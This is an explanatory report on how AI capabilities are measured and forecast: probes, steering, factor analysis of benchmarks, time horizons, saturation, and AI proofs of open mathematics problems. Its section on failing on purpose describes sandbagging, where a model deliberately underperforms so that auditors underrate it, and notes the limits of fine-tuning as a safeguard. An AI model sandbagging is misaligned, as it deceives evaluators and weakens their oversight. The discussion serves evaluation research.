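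Snell and colleagues' own aim was to predict abilities that a stronger model would show without fine-tuning. They ranked models by pretraining loss, which is the average surprise at the next token and falls as a model improves. On many tests, accuracy stays flat until the loss falls to a certain level, and then starts to rise:

$$\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Accuracy on a task stays at a baseline until a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, then rises as loss falls further. Fine-tuning raises this threshold, so weaker models begin to succeed, and fine-tuning on more examples raises it further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for various numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. They used the curve to forecast the loss at which models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

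They tried this on four tests where the answer was already known, including MMLU and GSM8K, using only models that could not yet do the task from a prompt. The forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the forecast used models trained with only a quarter as much computing as the first model to succeed.

Such a forecast doesn't depend on whether the fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it. If a weak model learns a task from a few hundred examples, a somewhat stronger one may manage without them. The method can therefore give evaluators early warning of a dangerous ability. But given the randomness that Zhao and colleagues found, a forecast for a single future model should be a probability. The method also requires training examples, so it can't predict success at a type of task that nobody has thought of.

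### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. Researchers train a small classifier called a probe to find out what information a hidden state contains. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about parts of speech.

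But a powerful probe could learn to make the distinction itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be number 17, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. The tags reflect nothing about language, so the second probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two probes' scores selectivity. The table shows their results for ELMo, an early language model.

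| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech about equally well, but the larger neural network does almost as well on the nonsense task. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Considering selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

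*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a control is needed but criticises this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The control task therefore rewards pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task.

One solution is to design the control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the right answer directly. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls,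 so they had detected more than position.

### When a probe does better than the model

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied how models judge what a request requires, using 920 requests classified by three yes-or-no questions: whether the answer needs information from outside the model, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether carrying out the request would change something, as booking a flight does. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94% of the requests. When the model was asked to classify the requests itself, with a description of the categories and four examples in the prompt, it got all three right for only 68%. Three other models showed gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

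The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests and the model was given only four, so the probes' higher scores don't establish that the model "knew" the answers and failed to express them. The gap was also much larger on the question that was more open to interpretation. The model scored 98% and the probe 99% on whether a request would change something, which is fairly clear-cut, but the model scored 79% and the probe 97% on whether a request needs outside information. The 1,600 examples may have taught the probe exactly which requests the researchers counted as needing it.

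Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, without access to Llama's hidden states. These scored 83–86%, so labelled examples alone could account for much of the 26-point gap. But the hidden states did contain information that the text classifiers missed. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gave the number of cables, the probe got 60% right and the text classifiers 36–39%. Fine-tuning the model on the same 1,600 examples would be a fairer test of it. Choo and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

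### Facts a model encodes but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, were more careful about what their probe could learn. They asked three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, about 1,700 hard-to-guess facts, such as who wrote a certain book or which label released a certain record. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher.

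They compared a linear probe on the hidden states with methods that use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to each answer or its response when asked whether an answer is true. They had trained the probe on different questions, mostly ones the model could already answer, so the probe couldn't have learned the tested facts from them. At most, it could have learned what the hidden states look like when an answer is right.

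One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by probability put only 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered 5 pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all 8 correctly.

Overall, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. Repeated sampling would have missed this knowledge, so a very low pass@k doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

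Recognising an answer is still much easier than finding one. Using the probe to pick the best of the model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Adding the correct answer to the list raised it to 32%.

### Changing the activity instead of reading it

Evidence that a model can use its internal information is stronger if researchers alter the hidden states and the model then performs the task. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this with small models that draw coloured shapes. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

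Early in training, the models tended to respond to a request for a small blue circle by drawing a familiar kind of circle, such as a large blue one. Later they drew it correctly, but well before then the researchers could get a small blue circle by directly adjusting the models' internal representations. The models had therefore learned to vary size and colour separately before they learned to connect that skill to the request. Park and colleagues suggest that large models may acquire abilities in the same order, although their experiments used only simple pictures and photographs of faces.

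Balasubramanian and colleagues obtained a similar effect in mathematics. They ran the same questions through a base model with 4 billion parameters and through a version its developers had trained further, and recorded how the hidden states differed. They then converted this difference to fit a base model with 14 billion parameters and added it to that model's activity as it worked. This raised the larger model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The further-trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%.

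The researchers added the same pattern for every question, and the pattern came from a smaller model, so it couldn't have contained the answers. The larger model therefore already had most of the ability to solve those extra problems. The method worked best where pretraining had prepared the model for the task. It isn't guaranteed to work in general, since steering failed to reveal the hidden abilities of the model organisms in *The Elicitation Game*.

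### Why stored information is not yet problem-solving

Finding information about a solution inside a model doesn't show that the model can use it. A chessboard in the middle of a game contains all the information a powerful enough program would need to work out whether White can force a win, but the board can't play chess. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible probe with enough training data could learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input.

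Recalling a fact also differs from solving a new problem. The maker of the Volvo B58 was probably in Gemma's training data, so the model only had to retrieve it, whereas a model has to construct the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, usually over many steps that depend on one another. Gekhman and colleagues could add the right answer to the list because they already had it. In research, finding that answer is often most of the work.

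Probes are also limited because researchers need correct labels to train them. Researchers can use probes to test whether a model represents the facts a problem depends on, or whether it can tell sound steps from unsound ones on problems with known solutions. Both tests would give useful evidence about parts of problem-solving. An intervention that leads a model to solve unfamiliar problems, as Balasubramanian and colleagues' method did with exam questions, is better evidence because the model has to combine those parts.

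### If a system might fail on purpose

A system may fail because of a poor prompt, a missing memory, bad luck or a lack of ability, but it might also do worse than it can on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This could happen because a developer wants the model to look less capable to an auditor, or because the model itself has learned to pursue a goal that a low score would serve.

The possibility that a model is holding back makes every failure weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. In the earlier example, the model had a 50% chance of having the ability and the tester's method found it 80% of the time, so a failure lowered the chance to about 17%. Suppose that half of the models with the ability would hold back, and that the method never works on those. It then finds the ability 40% of the time, and a failure lowers the chance only to about 38%. Repeating the method would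 not help much, but a success would still be evidence of the ability.

Fine-tuning is a partial safeguard because it can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show when prompted. It worked well on the password-locked models when Greenblatt and colleagues had good solutions to train on, and less reliably when they didn't. Evaluators would have no such solutions for a problem that no person can solve. They would have to train the model on problems that people have solved and hope that the effect carried over to harder ones, as it did from one subject to another in the password experiments.

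## Do scores on many different tests point to one general ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, caused it. If language models' scores show the same pattern, a model's results on existing tests might indicate how well it would do on problems that nobody has yet given it.

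*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Psychologists use factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, to find a few dimensions that account for most of these correlations. The largest is usually a general factor, which accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores.

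Psychologists agree about the correlations but not about their cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that makes people do well on all the tests. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the summary can exist without the capacity. If people had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, close to the figure for real tests, even though nobody had a general ability.

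### Factor analysis on five invented models

The table gives made-up scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Mathematics correlates with coding at 0.8 and with history at 0.9, and coding correlates with history at 0.6. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, rescales the tests to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation. The weights are 0.62 for mathematics, 0.54 for coding and 0.57 for history, so the result is almost a plain average. It accounts for 85% of the variation. If the tests had been uncorrelated, no weighted sum could have accounted for more than a third. The remaining 15% includes individual strengths and weaknesses.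 For example, model D is better at history and worse at coding than its overall score would predict.

The percentage also depends on how many tests there are. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 67% of the variance in scores with three tests but 54% with twelve. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore weaker evidence of one general ability than the same percentage from many tests.

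### What researchers have found in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The fit was poor by the usual statistical standards, though a second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same factors.

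Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT may have had too much influence on the result. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and none of the other 27 models scored above 1.04. When two models are far ahead on a group of tests, those tests will correlate strongly whatever they measure. One of the tests on this factor, BBQ, measures social bias, yet it correlated with grade-school mathematics at 0.97. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reason to avoid a biased answer, but the two outliers could also explain the correlation.

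Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of a much larger sample, 591 models, on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, a larger share than in people. However, the tests covered a narrower range than a human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. Three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test.

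Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed 77 base models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in test scores, and three together accounted for about 97%. They report similar results for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, including GPT-4. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor across 156 models, and Krakauer found an even more dominant one in a small set of well-known models.

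| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Burnell and colleagues' method divides the variation among three correlated factors, which makes the largest one look smaller. Krakauer's figure is as high as 90% partly because it comes from only five tests. But in every study, models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

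In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the largest component, general capability, accounts for about half of the variation in scores on a set of newer benchmarks. A second, much smaller component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks with a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. The second component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

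### Could the scores rise together without a shared ability?

Newer models are usually better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose the five invented models came out one a year, from A in 2021 to E in 2025. If we subtract from each score the score we would expect for a model from that year, the correlation between coding and history falls from 0.6 to −0.46. We would then have no reason to expect a model that is good at coding for its year to be good at history too.

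Real models don't show such a complete reversal. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. So models that are unusually good at one thing for their time still tend to be good at the others.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived, because it accounted for only 64% of the variance among the four newest models on a set of four tests. But with so few models, the largest component would typically account for around 60% even if the four tests were unrelated. Another argument for growing specialisation is that when the general component was removed from all 19 models' scores, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this is arithmetic, because removing something close to a model's average leaves remainders that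 add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the models specialise.

Model size has a similar effect to release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it partly tracked the number of parameters. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, the general component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

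These adjustments for model size are hard to interpret. If larger models do better because each has a larger store of separate skills, then size produces a misleading general factor. But if training a larger model gives it a better general problem-solving mechanism, controlling for size removes what researchers are looking for. The adjusted correlations can show that size isn't the whole explanation, but they can't distinguish these two possibilities.

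Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty in terms of two possible worlds, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that are good at many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it is strong in coding but not equally strong in advanced mathematics.

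Thomson's explanation can also account for the correlations between language models' test scores. If each test drew on 73 of 100 unrelated skills instead of 50, the expected correlation between two tests would be 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

A factor that describes differences between models may not correspond to anything inside any one model. More expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better radios, so a single "quality" factor would account for many differences between cars, but repairing a car's radio doesn't improve its brakes. Factor analysis can also miss a general problem-solving mechanism that does exist. If every model had the same mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it would cause no differences in their scores.

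The correlations between test scores also depend on which systems are in the sample. A chess engine can only play chess, and the tiny puzzle-solving programs can only solve coloured-grid puzzles. Adding a few hundred such systems would weaken the correlations without changing any language model. To find out whether one model's abilities have a common basis, researchers need to change that model and see which abilities change together, as they did when examples of programming brought out a model's hidden mathematical ability.

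### Item response theory and a common scale

Even if the cause of the general factor is unclear, a single score can be a convenient way to compare models that have taken different tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, with this formula:

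$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that share none. If GPT-4 was tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, researchers can use its two scores to estimate how much harder the new one is. They can then compare an early model tested only on the easy benchmark with a recent one tested only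 on the hard one. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them using WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out the deeper problem that the spacing of the scores comes from assumptions in the statistical model. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. So although Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, problem-solving ability isn't necessarily growing at a steady rate.

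The scale can't be evidence that models have one general ability either, because its formula assumes that they do. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula's errors are still informative. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini models on GeoBench, which involves images.

### Measuring ability in hours

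The testing organisation METR uses a more familiar unit, time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human professional takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates the human time for each task, then uses the model's successes and failures to fit a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of that time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks therefore has a horizon of two hours.

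On tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and perhaps every four months in 2024. The trend is clearer than any single measurement. For example, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

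The uncertainty comes partly from a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set included only 14 tasks estimated to take between one and four hours, the range in which most of the progress in 2025 occurred. One more success among these 14 tasks raises the success rate on them by seven percentage points. METR later expanded the set, but by February 2026 it described even the new version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

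The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons in other fields have grown in a similar way but from different levels, and METR expects those levels to differ by several orders of magnitude. In preliminary results from 2025, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was roughly a hundredth of those for software, competition mathematics and science questions. We would expect similar growth if models were gaining a general ability, but also if developers were working on every field at once. In either case, we can infer little about the horizon in another field from a horizon of eight hours in software.

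METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do, because the tasks require little background knowledge of a particular workplace. A model with that horizon can't be assumed to do an experienced employee's daily work. The length of a task also doesn't show how much problem-solving it requires. Copying figures between spreadsheets can take as long as looking for the idea behind a proof.

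### Profiles of abilities

An overall score can hide a weakness that decides whether a model succeeds at a task. Suppose two models both average 70% across seven abilities. One scores 70% on each, while the other scores 80% on six and 10% on memory. Only the first has much chance in a long game where the player has to remember earlier moves.

Psychologists' standard list of human abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It has the general factor at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and many narrower ones below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and quantitative knowledge. Krakauer reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used this theory in 2025 to define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

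A list of human abilities makes it easy to see where an AI model falls short of people, but abilities may not group the same way in AI models. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to divide into four of the human categories: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The statistical model based on those categories failed, and they instead found the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. A similar mismatch could make an AI model's profile misleading, because a high score for fluid reasoning may not mean the same thing as it does in a person.

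Another approach is to score each question on several demand scales, according to how much knowledge, reasoning or other ability it requires, then find the highest level that a model can usually handle on each scale. If a question needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning, a model with level 5 knowledge but level 3 reasoning will probably fail. The *ADELE technical blog*, from one such project, argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering nearly every relevant aspect of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble one for people. Without such a set for AI, studies reach conflicting results, such as Burnell and colleagues' three factors and Ilić's single one.

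Demand scales have an advantage over factor analysis for judging unseen abilities, because a researcher can rate a new task just by reading it, whereas factor analysis can't place the task until some models have attempted it. Rating by reading works less well for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how much knowledge or reasoning a solution requires until someone finds it.

### Predicting results on new tasks

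The best test of these measures is whether they predict a model's success on tasks that weren't used to calculate them. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to estimate the relationship between their capability scores and METR's time horizons, and the rest to check it. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Combining many tests therefore seems to help, although capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date, which makes the prediction easier.

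Kearns tried to predict the top 20% of scores on each of the 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, then used the lower 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how scores on it related to those abilities.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.47 |
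| Kearns's ability factors, which also take account of size | 1.16 |

Scores on other tasks predicted performance on the withheld task much better than size alone did. The difference between the two methods that used those scores was not statistically significant, and 70% of it came from a single task, working out when in the day a person could have been free. The prediction was also fairly easy, because the withheld task came from the same collection as the others and the weaker models had already attempted it.

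Ruan and colleagues report that they could precisely predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent on tasks that take many steps, using only simple benchmarks and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

None of these results establishes that the scores predict success on a fundamentally new kind of problem. Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

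A general score predicts which model will do best on a new test more reliably than it predicts whether any model will succeed. Even if the correlation were perfect and the test ranked five models in the order of their general scores, all five could score below 1%. Something close to this happened when ARC-AGI-3 came out and the leading models, which did well on most other tests, solved almost none of it.

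### What the tests measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Kearns points out that people who use a model care whether it can do mathematics, not whether it passes a particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will give a better estimate than any one of them, just as averaging several measurements reduces error.

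Averaging scores across tests reduces unrelated errors, such as a few wrong answers in each answer key, but not errors that all the tests share. Ten thermometers hanging in direct sunlight will agree closely, but their readings will all be too high. Similarly, if a model's training data included material resembling all ten mathematics benchmarks, its average score would be as inflated as the individual scores. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

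A good mathematics test should also agree more closely with other mathematics tests than with tests of other subjects. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with nearly as much agreement between different subjects as within the same subject. These benchmarks can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but they are not much use for identifying what a model is especially good at. Epoch AI warns that the correlations are higher when the models' release dates are further apart, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

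### When every model gets full marks

Once all the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, so it contributes nothing to a factor analysis of those models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a recent study that found signs of this saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Writing harder benchmarks is slow and expensive, so the paper's own experiments test whether the way a model solves an easy problem reveals how it would do on a hard one.

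The experiments used 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers selected questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They gave an AI judge only correct solutions to these questions, including the models' written reasoning and tool use. The judge compared each new model's solutions with those of older models whose ability was known, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how the new model would do on harder questions.

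The judge's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model was as good as the average older one. That baseline is weak because it ignores the usual improvement from older models to newer ones. But the judge also did much better than a method based on simple features such as solution length, which had an error of 0.86. The judge's advantage over the baseline was statistically reliable for coding and cybersecurity but not for science or mathematics.

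The method failed badly in an earlier period, when the first widely available reasoning models appeared. For mathematics in early 2025, the average squared error was 0.24 for ordinary models and 6.20 for reasoning models. The judge, which had only older, non-reasoning models for comparison, greatly underestimated the reasoning models' ability. The method is therefore least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is when evaluators most need a warning. Hiding a model's reasoning, as companies often do, also made the predictions three to four times less accurate in coding, cybersecurity and science.

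### Letting a model write the tests

Evaluators could also use AI to produce new tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model create tasks for another and write programs to score the answers. The first model is given some of the earlier tasks, adjusts the difficulty to the other model's performance and discards ideas too similar to existing tasks. When GPT-4o played both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from legal questions to puzzle design.

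The method found abilities and failures that a fixed benchmark could easily miss. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online, but it made mistakes when doing three simple arithmetic operations in a row. About one in five proposals was still new at the end of the run, so 5,000 attempts had not exhausted even the tasks that GPT-4o could propose.

Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though it was slightly too generous. Some mistakes got through, including one in a puzzle that Lu and colleagues single out as a success. The puzzle describes a solid that, taken literally, is seven units tall from the front and five from the side, and GPT-4o answered confidently without mentioning the contradiction. Agreement between the automatic judge and the human reviewers was lowest on tasks that people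 rated very difficult, so the scoring is least reliable on the tasks where an unexpected ability would matter most.

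## What do AI solutions to open research problems show?

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have memorised the answer. A correct proof is also very unlikely to be a lucky guess. And if experts have worked on the problem for decades, their failure to solve it is good evidence that it is hard.

Researchers first have to check that the problem was unsolved. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that people had already published, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, said the label meant only that he knew of no solution.

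In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof. They chose ten problems from their own research whose solutions had never been on the internet, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI had first said six. The count depended on experts reading the answers, because no program could check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its staff gave the model some help by suggesting retries and picking the best attempts. But because outsiders picked the problems, OpenAI couldn't have chosen ones that suited its model.

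### From a geometry puzzle to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped OpenAI check the proof, calling it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far".

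That description was soon out of date. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in August OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems, found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

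A lack of attempts doesn't explain these results, although it may be the only reason some other open problems remain unsolved. One of the August solutions was in an area that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Others answered questions whose importance he felt "in my bones", as Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Waves from many directions can pile up at one point, as light does under a magnifying glass. The conjecture is, roughly, that such peaks can't last, so a wave averaged over a short time is smoother than it may be at a single moment. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. The problems are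 related because a wave can be split into narrow, needle-like beams and focuses most where many of them overlap. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced the proof along with a version that a computer could check.

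The most famous result came in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it has consequences for prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are up to any limit. Up to a million, it predicts about 78,628, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error up to a number *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

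Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function's zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how far the count of primes can differ from the formula. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line, at 1/2.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a partial result that ruled out zeros above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For primes up to 10²⁴, that is around 10²¹, compared with around 10¹² under the full hypothesis, ignoring some smaller factors. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

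### What a 9% success rate means

The partial result was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, which solve or make progress on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved only special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

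OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

The 9% is an average over one list of problems, and a different list could give a very different figure. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% that OpenAI reported in an earlier announcement. According to an unconfirmed rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on social media, the ten August solutions came from about 500 attempted problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. Developers could prevent such guesswork by always publishing how many problems they tried.

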